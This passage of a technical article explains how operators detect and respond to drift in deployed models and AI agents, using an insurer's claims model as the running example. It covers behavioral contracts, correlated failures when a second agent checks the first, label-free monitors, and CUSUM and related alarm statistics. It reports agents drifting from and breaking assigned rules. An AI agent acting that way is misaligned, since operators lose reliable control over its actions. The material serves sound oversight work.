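### A mathematical bound on an agent's drift

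Rules about tone, thoroughness or confidence are harder to enforce from outside. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a contract that separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. Software checks each step and prompts the agent to correct itself after it breaks a soft rule.

Bhardwaj measures drift with a score, D, that runs from 0 to 1. This D is different from the one in the retraining formula. It combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference session. The score is assumed to change according to

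dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the agent's natural rate of drift, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Drift and correction balance at D = α/γ, which is the long-run average. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2, the average is 0.1.

The bound follows from the equation, but the equation assumes the most important point, that something pulls the agent back in proportion to how far it has drifted. It also assumes that α, γ and the size of the noise stay constant. If an update from the supplier doubles α, the long-run average doubles too. Bhardwaj's main condition, that γ exceeds α, guarantees only that the average is below 1, the highest possible score. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats a quantitative theorem about how contracts hold up under drift as an open problem.

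Bhardwaj's experiments give limited support. Four models acted as financial advisers in sessions of 12 turns, and the highest average score at any turn was 0.264. Under the equation, a score that starts below its long-run level should rise fastest at first and then flatten. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models also drifted more in the second half. Twelve turns are too few to show whether the later rise would have stopped.

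A second experiment removed parts of the contract in sessions of six turns. Removing the recovery mechanism changed neither the compliance scores nor each model's average drift score, which stayed at 0.084 for GPT-5.2 and 0.153 for Mistral Large 3, for example. If recovery supplied the corrective pull, drift should have increased without it. Bhardwaj's overall reliability index fell by about 0.21, but that index includes a separate term for recovery.

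Contracts improved compliance with hard rules in two of seven models, from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. These gains are useful, but 88% compliance is too low for a rule such as a payment cap.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes more cautious claims about what such a system can guarantee. It points out that an agent can obey every hard rule and still drift on the soft ones. Its reliability certificates apply only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents, so they don't cover many of the changes that cause drift.

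They also tested an assumption behind another common safeguard, using a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. In 6,000 retail and financial tasks, two copies of the same model worked in sequence. The first failed on 39% of tasks and the second on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15%, but both failed on 36%. When at least one failed, both did 90% of the time. Using a different supplier's model as the second agent lowered this to 79%. Some failures may have passed from the first agent to the second, but copies that worked separately also tended to fail together. An insurer shouldn't count a second copy of its claims agent as an independent check.

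### The case for detection

A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues for monitoring a system's behaviour as it runs, because each step an agent takes can be reasonable while the sequence goes wrong. For example, a claims agent might find a relevant but incomplete repair record, draw a plausible conclusion from it and store that conclusion for later claims. Checks on each step would pass, because none of them tests whether the steps make sense together.

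The commentary therefore recommends looking for patterns over time, such as similar cases getting different treatment or outcomes moving away from what the operator expected. When a pattern appears, the operator adjusts the system while it runs, for example by restricting its actions. This is an argument for combining detection with correction. It is based on reasoning, without measurements of how often this kind of drift occurs or how reliably operators catch it.

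Bhardwaj also puts measurement first, arguing that contracts are useful mainly because they make violations visible. Sessions with contracts recorded 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations each, compared with 0.3 or fewer in sessions without them. The reason for this gap is unclear, because Bhardwaj used the same software to check recordings of the sessions without contracts, and it should have found any hidden violations there too.

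A better argument for detection is that the alternatives leave gaps. Robustness training covers only changes that the makers foresaw, and external limits cover only harms that someone could write a rule against. An operator also needs evidence that these measures still work. Even a guarantee is of little use if it depends on the mix of claims and nobody checks that mix.

### Where detection falls short

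Detection can't prevent the mistakes that happen before an alarm. That is a serious weakness when harm is irreversible, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or pays a fraudster who then disappears. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that compensation cannot undo every harm either. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the only way to enforce a limit on an irreversible operation is to refuse the action before it runs. If software withholds the result afterwards, the action has already happened.

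Detection may help prevent harm if warning signs come first. Bhardwaj argues that an agent's mix of actions can shift before it breaks a rule. That may be true of gradual drift, but an agent that loses a rule in a single summary might break it at the next step. Making the action reversible for a while is more dependable. If the insurer holds payments to new bank accounts for three days and audits them within two, it can still cancel a bad payment.

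Slow drift is also hard to detect. As calculated earlier, the daily audits would take about a year and a half to reveal a rise of 0.1 percentage points a quarter. By then the model would have misrouted about 1,890 extra claims, slightly more than the 1,800 from a sudden rise of three points that went unnoticed for 60 days. Regular retraining suits this case better because it doesn't need an alarm and its error floor is lower when drift is slow.

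Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a serious mistake went from one claim in 10,000 to three, the daily audits would find about 11 cases a year instead of four, and the system would make 73 more of these mistakes that year. The insurer could find the change sooner by regularly testing the system on cases built to provoke the mistake, but someone has to think of the mistake first. If the mistake is severe enough, setting a limit is safer than relying on detection.

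Another objection is that calling drift inevitable gives makers an excuse for weak validation. A maker who tested 20 versions on the same 2,000 claims might report an error rate of 5% for a model whose true rate was always 7%. If nobody checks until six months after launch, the maker can blame the higher rate on drift. It is also doubtful that drift is inevitable, since several of the hospital and mental-health models described earlier stayed stable for years.

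The reply is that detection depends on good validation, because operators need a sound baseline to tell what has changed. This answers the charge only if they check the baseline early. The insurer can compare the 2,000 labels from its first 20 days of audits with the validation result. An error rate of 7% that soon would suggest a flawed test, or a change between last year's data and the launch, rather than gradual change after launch. O'Reilly's commentary is right that makers can't specify an agent's behaviour completely in advance, but this doesn't justify specifying or testing less of it.

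### Choosing by reversibility, speed and labels

The choice should start with whether the organisation can undo the harm an action could cause. If it can't, the organisation should block the action, cap it or require a person's approval, and use detection only as a backup. If no one can write a suitable rule and no one has time to approve each action, the system shouldn't be able to take that kind of action.

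For reversible harm, the choice depends on how much damage would build up before anyone could respond:

loss before response = cases per day × rise in error rate × cost per mistake × days until response

The days until response include the wait for labels, the detection delay and the time needed to act. Suppose an insurer processes 1,000 claims a day, correcting a misrouted claim costs £50, and the error rate rises by three percentage points. The insurer loses an extra £1,500 a day. If labels arrive in one day and the insurer needs ten more to raise an alarm and respond, it loses £16,500. If labels take 60 days and the other steps still take ten, it loses £105,000. An insurer willing to lose £50,000 could rely on detection in the first case. In the second, it would need faster labels, fewer claims a day or a tighter limit on what the model may do alone.

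The rule can give different answers for different actions by the same system:

| Mistake or change | Reversible? | Speed of harm | Labels | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending a routine claim to an adjuster | Usually | Slow | Within days | Detection |
| Paying a fraudster | Rarely | Immediate | Often after months | Payment cap and a hold |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | No | Immediate | Too late to help | Block the action |
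| Gradual rise in repair prices | Usually | Slow | Within days | Regular retraining |

Operators also have to decide how strict limits should be at first, when they don't know how likely a mistake is. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues for starting with strict limits, because blocking a legitimate action causes problems that can be reversed, while the harm from allowing a dangerous one may be permanent. It also argues that only a person should relax a limit after a violation, since an attacker could trigger violations on purpose if software loosened the limit automatically.

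This works well for payments and deletions, but blocking can also have irreversible effects. If a hospital suppresses a sepsis warning because its model has become unreliable, a patient may die for lack of treatment. The hospital therefore needs another way to identify patients at risk before it switches the warnings off.

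## Choosing what to monitor

An insurer can monitor for drift using the claims that arrive (inputs), the routes the model gives them (outputs), the share of audited claims that the model misrouted (errors), or consequences such as fraud losses and complaints (harm). Inputs and outputs are available immediately and take almost no effort to record, but neither shows whether the model routed a claim correctly.

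| Signal | Cost | Delay | A failure in the claims example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Computing time | None | A new inspection rule changes the right route for burst-pipe claims, but the claims look the same |
| Outputs | Computing time | None | The model wrongly releases 15 more claims a day and wrongly refers 15 more, so the share it refers doesn't change |
| Errors on labelled claims | A senior adjuster's time for each audit | Days for an audit, months for an outcome such as proven fraud | The error rate stays at 5%, but the mistakes now fall on large claims instead of small ones |
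| Harm | Investigations, plus the harm itself | Weeks to years | Few people complain about a payment they should not have received, so complaints miss most wrongful payments |

Harm matters most to the insurer, but it is hard to trace to the model. Fraud losses can rise because there are more fraudsters, even if the model still catches the same share of them. Monitoring outputs is most useful when the model is rented. If the supplier changes it, the model may suddenly refer a larger share of claims even though the claims have not changed.

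### Two worlds with identical claims

Suppose the insurer receives exactly the same claims next month whether or not the burst-pipe rule takes effect on the first day. The model misroutes 5% of them under the old rules and 8% if the new rule applies. Because the model is frozen, its outputs are the same in both cases. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs therefore has identical data, and will raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. A better statistical test can't fix this, for the same reason that no learning method escapes the impossibility theorems.

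In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four label-free measures on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans, while leaving the borrowers' details unchanged, had no effect on any of the measures. Solozobov notes that this was inevitable because the measures never use the outcomes. Distorting the borrowers' details did set off the measures, but also reversing up to 20% of outcomes didn't change any reading. An input alarm therefore can't show how much of the damage comes from changed outcomes.

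The boundary between classes can change without a change in the data, as the burst-pipe rule shows, although Microsoft's *Understanding and adapting to data drift* states that this does not happen. The two often change together, as when higher repair prices change both the sums claimed and the correct routes, so input monitoring catches some concept drift. But an insurer can't infer from stable inputs that its model is still accurate.

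### Alarms about harmless changes

A common measure of input change is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst sorts cases into categories and adds up, over all categories,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Solozobov describes a PSI above 0.2 as the usual industry threshold for drift. Applied to the mix of motor and home claims, it gives the insurer poor guidance:

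| Change | PSI | Error rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home claims rise from 20% to 50% | 0.42 | 6.5% |
| Home claims fall from 20% to 5% | 0.23 | 4.25% |
| Burst-pipe rule takes effect | 0 | 8% |

The fall in home claims sets off an alarm even though the model now makes fewer mistakes, and the most damaging change has a PSI of zero.

Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues found this problem in three IBM sales-forecasting models (*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, 2022). They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shares of old and new values below each possible cut-off and takes the largest difference. Every test they reported was highly significant, yet forecast errors stayed stable. With 332,000 records in each sample, a difference of 0.33 percentage points is enough for significance at the 5% level. For an insurer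 comparing two months of 30,000 claims each, 1.1 points would be enough. The IBM data covered less than a month per model, so the study shows that significant changes can be harmless, but not how often they are.

Tests on small samples, by contrast, can miss large changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the share of male patients in sets of chest X-rays. Their most sensitive method detected the change in sets of 4,000 images only when the increase reached 40%, and never detected it in sets of 500. Whether a test detects drift therefore depends on the sample size as well as the size of the change.

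Kore and colleagues also followed 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group through the arrival of COVID-19. The input monitor detected the change after a delay, while the model's average AUC barely moved. They think a hospital can still use such an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels and retest the model. When they shifted the data artificially, scores for single diseases moved more than the average over all 14 findings, so an average can hide problems with individual diseases.

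### Tracking errors instead of change

An alternative is to raise an alarm only when performance gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the average loss by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. The loss can be the error rate or any other measure with a fixed maximum, such as the cost of a mistake, capped at a policy's limit.

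Their method calculates an upper bound on the loss at validation and a lower bound on the average loss since launch. It raises an alarm when

lower bound since launch > upper bound at validation + tolerance

For the insurer, the upper bound on the error rate at validation is about 6%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the average error rate, calculated from the audits, exceeds 7%. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this lower bound stays valid however often the insurer checks it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, moving the digits off-centre consistently made the model perform worse, while other distortions that look worse to a person did not.

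One weakness is that the average includes all results since launch. If the model misroutes 5% of claims for 300 days and 8% after that, the average takes another 600 days to reach 7%, even with perfect measurement. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

### Detecting harm without labels

The method above needs labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with a second model that predicts where the first one goes wrong. For the insurer, it would work like this:

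1. Train the second model on labelled claims to predict, from the claim alone, how likely the first model is to misroute it.
2. On other labelled claims, choose a cut-off above which the second model flags a claim. At most 20% of the flagged claims may be ones that the first model routed correctly. Among the cut-offs that meet this limit, pick the one that catches the most mistakes.
3. Once the system is in use, track the share of claims flagged.
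4. Subtract the share of wrongly flagged claims found in step 2, along with an allowance for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the share of claims misrouted.
5. Raise an alarm if this bound exceeds its counterpart from the labelled claims by more than the tolerance.

Suppose the second model flags 4% of all claims at validation, made up of 3.2% that are misrouted and 0.8% that are fine. If it later flags 9%, the method gives a lower bound of 8.2% for the share of claims that are misrouted, before allowing for sampling error. A cautious version of the test compares this bound with the full validation error of 5%. A more sensitive version, which Amoukou and colleagues used in their main experiments, compares it with the 3.2% that the second model correctly flagged at validation.

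Because labels are missing, the inference in step 4 relies on the assumption that the share of cases the second model flags but the first model gets right has averaged no higher since launch than in the labelled data. In the experiments, this assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the share was often less than one percentage point too high, which matters little if the rise in errors is large.

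Amoukou and colleagues created harmful shifts by removing most of one group from the training data of models that predicted outcomes such as house prices or bicycle rentals, then bringing the group back later. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test, run on the true errors, would have raised an alarm. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the second model's predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. This set-up favours the method, because the mistakes were concentrated in a group that a second model could learn to recognise.

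Natural changes were harder to detect. Models trained on one US state's 2014 census data predicted who earned over $50,000 in other states and later years. The method missed 52% of the harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false. In a test on health-survey data, a rival method called Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, compared with 74% for the first method, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4%.

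The assumption helps prevent false alarms but does not prevent missed ones. After the burst-pipe rule takes effect, the second model flags the same 4% of claims as before, so the alarm doesn't go off even though the error rate rises to 8%. Other label-free methods also depend on assumptions the operator can't check without labels. Some estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this is valid only while the model stays calibrated. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves guarantees for a monitor called D3M, but only under assumptions about how conditions change.

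### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this kind of assumption by requiring at least one current label at every step. A second model supplies a predicted label for every case, and the true labels correct its mistakes. For an error rate, their estimate can be written as

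estimate = e + η × (u − a)

Here e is the error rate among the audited claims. The second model proposes its own route for each claim, and u is the share of unaudited claims on which the two models disagree. a is the same share among audited claims. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the audits find 7% of claims misrouted, and the two models disagree on 10% of audited claims but 12% of unaudited ones. The audited sample probably contained too many easy claims, so the estimate should be higher than 7%. With η = 0.5, it is 8%.

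If the insurer picks claims for audit at random, u and a are equal on average, however bad the second model is. The correction therefore adds no bias, and random selection replaces the untestable assumption. Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and proved that the limit on false alarms still holds.

The benefit depends on η. Suppose 8% of claims are wrong, the models disagree on 11%, and 6% fall into both groups. With 100 audited and 900 unaudited claims a day, the best η is 0.47, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 149 audits alone. With η = 1, the estimate would be slightly less precise than one from the 100 audits alone. Zhang and colleagues choose η from recent data but exclude the current step, because including it could introduce bias. Another drawback is that the corrected estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%, so the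 bounds have to allow for that wider range.

The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and by default capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 25%. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the true error exceeded the allowed level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 using labels alone, and a label-free method raised none. In another test, a small language model faced harder questions from step 200, and its error exceeded the allowed level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 using labels alone. Alarms came earlier with a stronger second model, on average at step 509 with the smallest model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The method usefully shortens the delay, but monitoring with few labels is still slow.

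### When labels arrive late

As calculated earlier, if labels take 60 days to arrive, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% produces 1,800 excess errors before monitoring can begin to detect it. Each further day spent collecting enough labels to trigger an alarm adds 30 more. Prediction-powered monitoring can't shorten the wait, because it needs labels for current cases. Solozobov gives typical label delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

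How much a label delay matters depends on how fast the drift happens. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the drift takes to complete. If repair prices move to a new level over 30 days and labels take 60, the ratio is 2, and the conditions a label describes no longer hold by the time it arrives. At a ratio of 0.25, the insurer would receive labels from early in the change while prices were still moving.

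*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm went off several steps later than with instant labels. With a month's delay it never went off, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, which left little time for it to do so.

Labels may also cover only some claims. Suppose a sixth of claims need referral, and the model wrongly releases 20% of those and wrongly refers 2% of the rest. Its error rate is 5%, and two-thirds of its mistakes are wrongful releases. If only referred claims get a full reading, the insurer will never find the wrongful releases. It will also miss the effect of the burst-pipe rule, which adds only wrongful releases. Auditing a random sample of all claims avoids this bias.

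*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes a stopgap for claims whose labels are still pending. If the model gives a route a 90% chance of being right, the monitor counts the claim as 0.9 right and 0.1 wrong until the label arrives. Here too, the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's calibration. On real data, this method restored the recall estimate (the share of claims needing referral that the model refers) in some settings, but it only partly corrected other measures.

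Prati and de Faria also recommend tracking recall separately from specificity, the share of claims fit for release that the model releases. If the share of claims needing referral doubles to a third, the model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, even though the model handles both kinds of claim as well as before. This would set off an alarm based on the error rate but not one based on recall and specificity. Prati and de Faria consider such an alarm false, but an insurer may disagree, because 30 more claims are misrouted each day. Recall and specificity are most useful for finding the cause of a rise in errors.

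The most direct remedy for late labels is to audit a random sample immediately instead of waiting for outcomes. Audits can miss well-hidden fraud, so the insurer should still compare audit results with outcomes later. It can also use input and output alarms to decide when to order extra audits. In a test on cancer images, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) found that raising the label delay from 0 to 100 increased detection time only from 20 to 21, but recovery time from 54 to 78. Even when an early warning works, an operator needs labels to confirm that the system is safe to use again.

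### Repeated tests and tool records for agents

An agent can give the right answer after a bad sequence of steps, so its operator needs to monitor the steps too. Three methods complement each other: running a fixed set of tasks repeatedly, comparing tool use with the baseline, and having people review a sample of real runs.

A fixed task set keeps the work the same, so a lasting change in results suggests a change in the agent, its tools or the grading. But the set can become outdated. Suppose the inspection rule changes and the insurer keeps last year's labels for its 2,000 held-out claims. An agent that wrongly releases burst-pipe claims will still score 95%, and one that follows the new rule will appear to have got worse. The insurer should correct the old labels when a rule changes and add recent claims as a separate set, so that it can still compare results on the original set.

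Ordinary randomness is easily mistaken for drift. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will score 85% or less in 32% of tests with 20 runs, and in 7% of tests with 100 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, the number of runs needed before and after is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

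If the insurer already knows the 90% very precisely from validation, about 315 new runs are enough.

The formula treats the runs as independent draws from one pool of tasks. Using the same tasks before and after usually takes somewhat fewer runs, because differences in difficulty between tasks no longer add noise. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and its success rate on the other half falls from 80% to 70%, about 580 runs before and 580 after are enough. But running each of 58 tasks ten times shows only whether the agent has changed on those tasks. Checking whether it has changed on its work in general requires adding tasks rather than repeating the same ones more often.

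Many operators use a language model to grade the runs, and that model can change as well. Kore and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where data drift can make automatically generated labels inaccurate. If the agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 85% after the supplier updates the grader, the operator can regrade stored runs from before the update to see whether the grader has become stricter.

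The correction that Zhang and colleagues use can also help here. If the new grader passes 84 of 100 randomly chosen runs and human reviewers pass 89 of them, the corrected pass rate is 85% + 5% = 90%, which suggests that the agent hasn't changed. With only 100 reviewed runs, the correction has a margin of error of four to five points.

Tool records take less work to monitor because they need no grader. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on how often an agent uses each tool, hands work to a person and completes its tasks. A fall in searches of the repair-cost database could reveal a problem before any labels arrive. It could also mean that fewer claims need a search, so the insurer should compare claims of the same type.

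AWS also recommends updating the baseline weekly or monthly, because a fixed one will eventually flag normal behaviour. But a moving baseline can hide slow drift. If the share of roof claims for which the agent requests photographs falls by one point a month, no monthly comparison will look alarming, but after 28 months the share will have fallen from 98% to 70%. The insurer should keep the validation baseline alongside the moving one.

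Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as an agent that cites the wrong policy but chooses the right route. But they are expensive, and small samples miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Reviewing only runs that ended in a complaint or a handover would find more faults per hour, but it couldn't show how common they are. The insurer can review both kinds of sample, provided it estimates the failure rate from the random one alone. Reviewers' standards can also shift, so reviewers should occasionally regrade old runs without knowing the original verdict.

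## Setting the alarm

The insurer audits 100 random claims a day and wants to know when the error rate has risen above the validated 5%. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day would not work, because a 5% chance of a false positive each time would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) replaced some of its earlier results for a similar reason. Those results came from a rule that treated each window of data separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a long run was higher than the stated rate.

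The threshold for an alarm in continuous use has to balance two quantities. The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes. Raising the threshold lengthens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounded 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

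### Page's CUSUM

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence that a change has happened. To look for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, the insurer would use it like this:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each audited claim that the model misrouted, add 0.470, which is ln(0.08/0.05).
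3. For each claim that it routed correctly, subtract 0.032, because ln(0.92/0.95) is −0.032.
4. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

Each step is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is at an 8% error rate than at 5%. On an average day at 5%, five errors and 95 correct answers lower the score by 0.70, so it stays near zero. At 8%, the score rises by an average of 0.81 a day.

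The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a later problem. Without it, the score would be about −255 after a year at 5%. If the error rate then rose to 8%, the score would take 315 days just to climb back to zero.

CUSUM also catches small changes faster than a Shewhart chart, which looks at each day separately. Suppose the insurer raised the alarm on any day with 13 or more errors. It would get a false alarm about every 680 days and take 18 days on average to notice a rise in the error rate to 8%. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval would take six or seven days.

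### The limit on detection speed

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how short the delay can be in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the results before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the result. For any rule with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, when γ is large,

worst-case average delay ≥ approximately ln γ / I

Here I, the information each observation carries about the change, is the KL divergence of the results after the change from those before it. It equals the average CUSUM step after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the bound by noting that the rule has to collect ln γ units of evidence before stopping, and each observation supplies I units on average.

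Lorden also proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows, and that a threshold of ln γ guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least γ. The proof treats CUSUM as a series of tests, with a new one starting at every observation. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching the threshold. Lorden showed that it then takes at least γ observations, on average, before any test reaches the threshold.

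George Moustakides strengthened this result in 1986. He showed that, for any γ, if the threshold makes the false-alarm interval exactly γ, no other rule with an interval of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay. Both results assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change.

If the insurer accepts one false alarm a year, or one per 36,500 audits, ln γ is 10.5. The table shows the delay for two possible rises, using a CUSUM tuned to each.

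| | Rise to 8% | Rise to 6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information per audit | 0.0081 | 0.00099 |
| Delay from ln γ / I | 1,300 audits (13 days) | 10,600 audits (106 days) |
| Excess errors in that time | 390 | 1,060 |
| Delay with an exactly tuned threshold | about 570 audits (6 days) | about 2,700 audits (27 days) |
| Excess errors in that time | about 170 | about 270 |

The smaller rise does more total harm before the alarm sounds. It causes a third as many excess errors a day, but by the first-order formula it takes about eight times as long to detect. This is because information grows roughly with the square of the change, while daily harm grows in proportion to it. Halving a small rise therefore halves the daily harm but roughly quadruples the delay, so the total harm roughly doubles.

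All these figures are approximations. The first-order formula is conservative here because the guaranteed threshold of 10.5 is much stricter than the insurer needs. For the rise to 8%, that threshold would give one false alarm in about 6 million audits, or more than 160 years. A threshold of about 5.4 would give one a year. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) notes that operators can find such thresholds by simulation. The shorter delays don't contradict Lorden's bound, which is exact only in the limit of very long intervals between false alarms.

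The delay also varies from one occasion to the next. In about one case in seven, detecting a rise to 8% with the threshold at 10.5 would take more than 1,900 audits.

A long average interval between false alarms can also hide frequent early ones. If a rule raises a false alarm at the first audit half the time and otherwise waits two years, the average interval is still about a year. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore adds the stronger requirement that the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations be at most n/γ. For the insurer, that would limit the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days to about 8%.

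### When the size of the change or the baseline is unknown

A CUSUM tuned to the wrong change can be very slow to raise an alarm. If the insurer tunes it to detect a rise to 8% but the rate rises only to 6%, the average step is still slightly negative, at −0.002. The score then reaches a threshold of 10.5 only by chance, which takes about 25,000 audits, or eight months. Itkin's formula for the delay of a mis-set score applies only if the average step is positive after the change.

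One remedy is to run several CUSUMs at once, such as one each for rises to 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%. Raising each threshold by ln 4, or about 1.4, keeps the guarantee of one false alarm a year for all four together. The higher thresholds add about two days to the delay in detecting a rise to 8% and 14 days for a rise to 6%.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, give a more general solution. Their method works for any measurement with fixed limits. It doesn't need to know the size of the change, and it needs only an upper limit m on the average before the change. With measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the method updates a total R after each result x:

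new R = (1 + old R) × (1 + λ(x/m − 1))

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each result affects the total. The method keeps a total for each of many values of λ and raises the alarm when a weighted average of these totals reaches γ. If m is 5% and λ is 0.0316, an error multiplies the total by 1.6 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.968. The logarithms of these factors are the CUSUM steps for detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

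Adding 1 each time starts a new test, and the total pools the evidence from all the tests. *E-detectors* (2022), which introduced the general method, explains that pooling can shorten the delay because no single test has to reach the threshold alone.

Ram and Ramdas proved that the false-alarm interval is at least γ for every distribution with an average of at most m. They also proved that, to first order, no method with this guarantee can have a shorter delay. The observations must be independent, drawn from one distribution before the change and another after it.

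An uncertain baseline can still slow detection. The validation result was consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. If the insurer sets m at 6% to be safe, the first-order delay in detecting a rise to 8% grows from 13 days to 33. More labels at validation would narrow the range and shorten this delay.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) needs neither a baseline nor a target. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly conditions change. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If the two error rates differ by more than a threshold, it signals drift and drops old results. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives the threshold as

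ε = √(ln(4W/δ) / 2m)

W is the number of results in the window, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. If the two parts contain a and b results, m is ab/(a + b).

This version is slow when errors are rare. With a year of audits at a 5% error rate and δ = 0.002, ADWIN would need about 14,000 further audits to confirm a rise to 8%. The formula allows for as much random variation as a series of coin tosses, although a 5% error rate varies much less. With a threshold based on the measured variation, ADWIN would confirm the rise several times faster.

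In the calibration runs of *When to Retrain* (2026), a δ of 0.002 gave no false alarms before the drift, while 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt drift. In the tests reported in *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one standard artificial data stream, both at its default setting and after calibration. When it did detect a change, it took between 56 and 5,320 observations to do so. Two older detectors, DDM and EDDM, did worse on false alarms, raising them on unchanging data at every setting tried. Operators should therefore test a detector on their own past data before trusting the default setting.

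### Gradual drift, seasons and moving baselines

CUSUM's delay figures are calculated for a sudden change. Suppose the error rate rises gradually, by 0.1 percentage points a quarter, and the insurer uses the CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 6%. On average, the score starts to climb only after the rate passes 5.5%, at about 15 months, and then takes roughly ten more months to reach 10.5. By then the model has made about 3,100 excess errors, far more than after either sudden rise.

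Monitoring over two timescales helps separate the current state from the long-run average. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested this on intervals that track how a model update affects performance. Under smooth drift, an interval that used all the data missed the current average 6.3% of the time, compared with 0.01% for one that restarted every 2,000 observations. Under sudden bursts, restarting reduced the misses from 15.6% to 6.5%, close to the 5% target. The paper recommends running both kinds. For the insurer, 2,000 audits cover only 20 days, too few to reveal a rise of 0.1 points a quarter, so it also needs the longer comparison.

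Seasonal changes can cause false alarms. If storms normally raise the error rate to 7% in January, the CUSUM for 8% climbs by about 9.5 that month, almost enough to reach the alarm threshold of 10.5. The insurer could give January its own baseline. To look for a rise from 7% to 10% that month, it would add 0.357 for each error and subtract 0.033 for each correct answer. But one January provides only about 3,100 audits, so a baseline estimated from it would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

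A monitor can also average over the whole cycle. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly choose among several options while conditions change. It concludes that a monitor needs to keep one full period of data to be robust to a repeating cycle, and it gives a way to learn a safe window without knowing the period. For a yearly cycle, the monitor would have to keep a year of data, which makes it slow to detect other changes.

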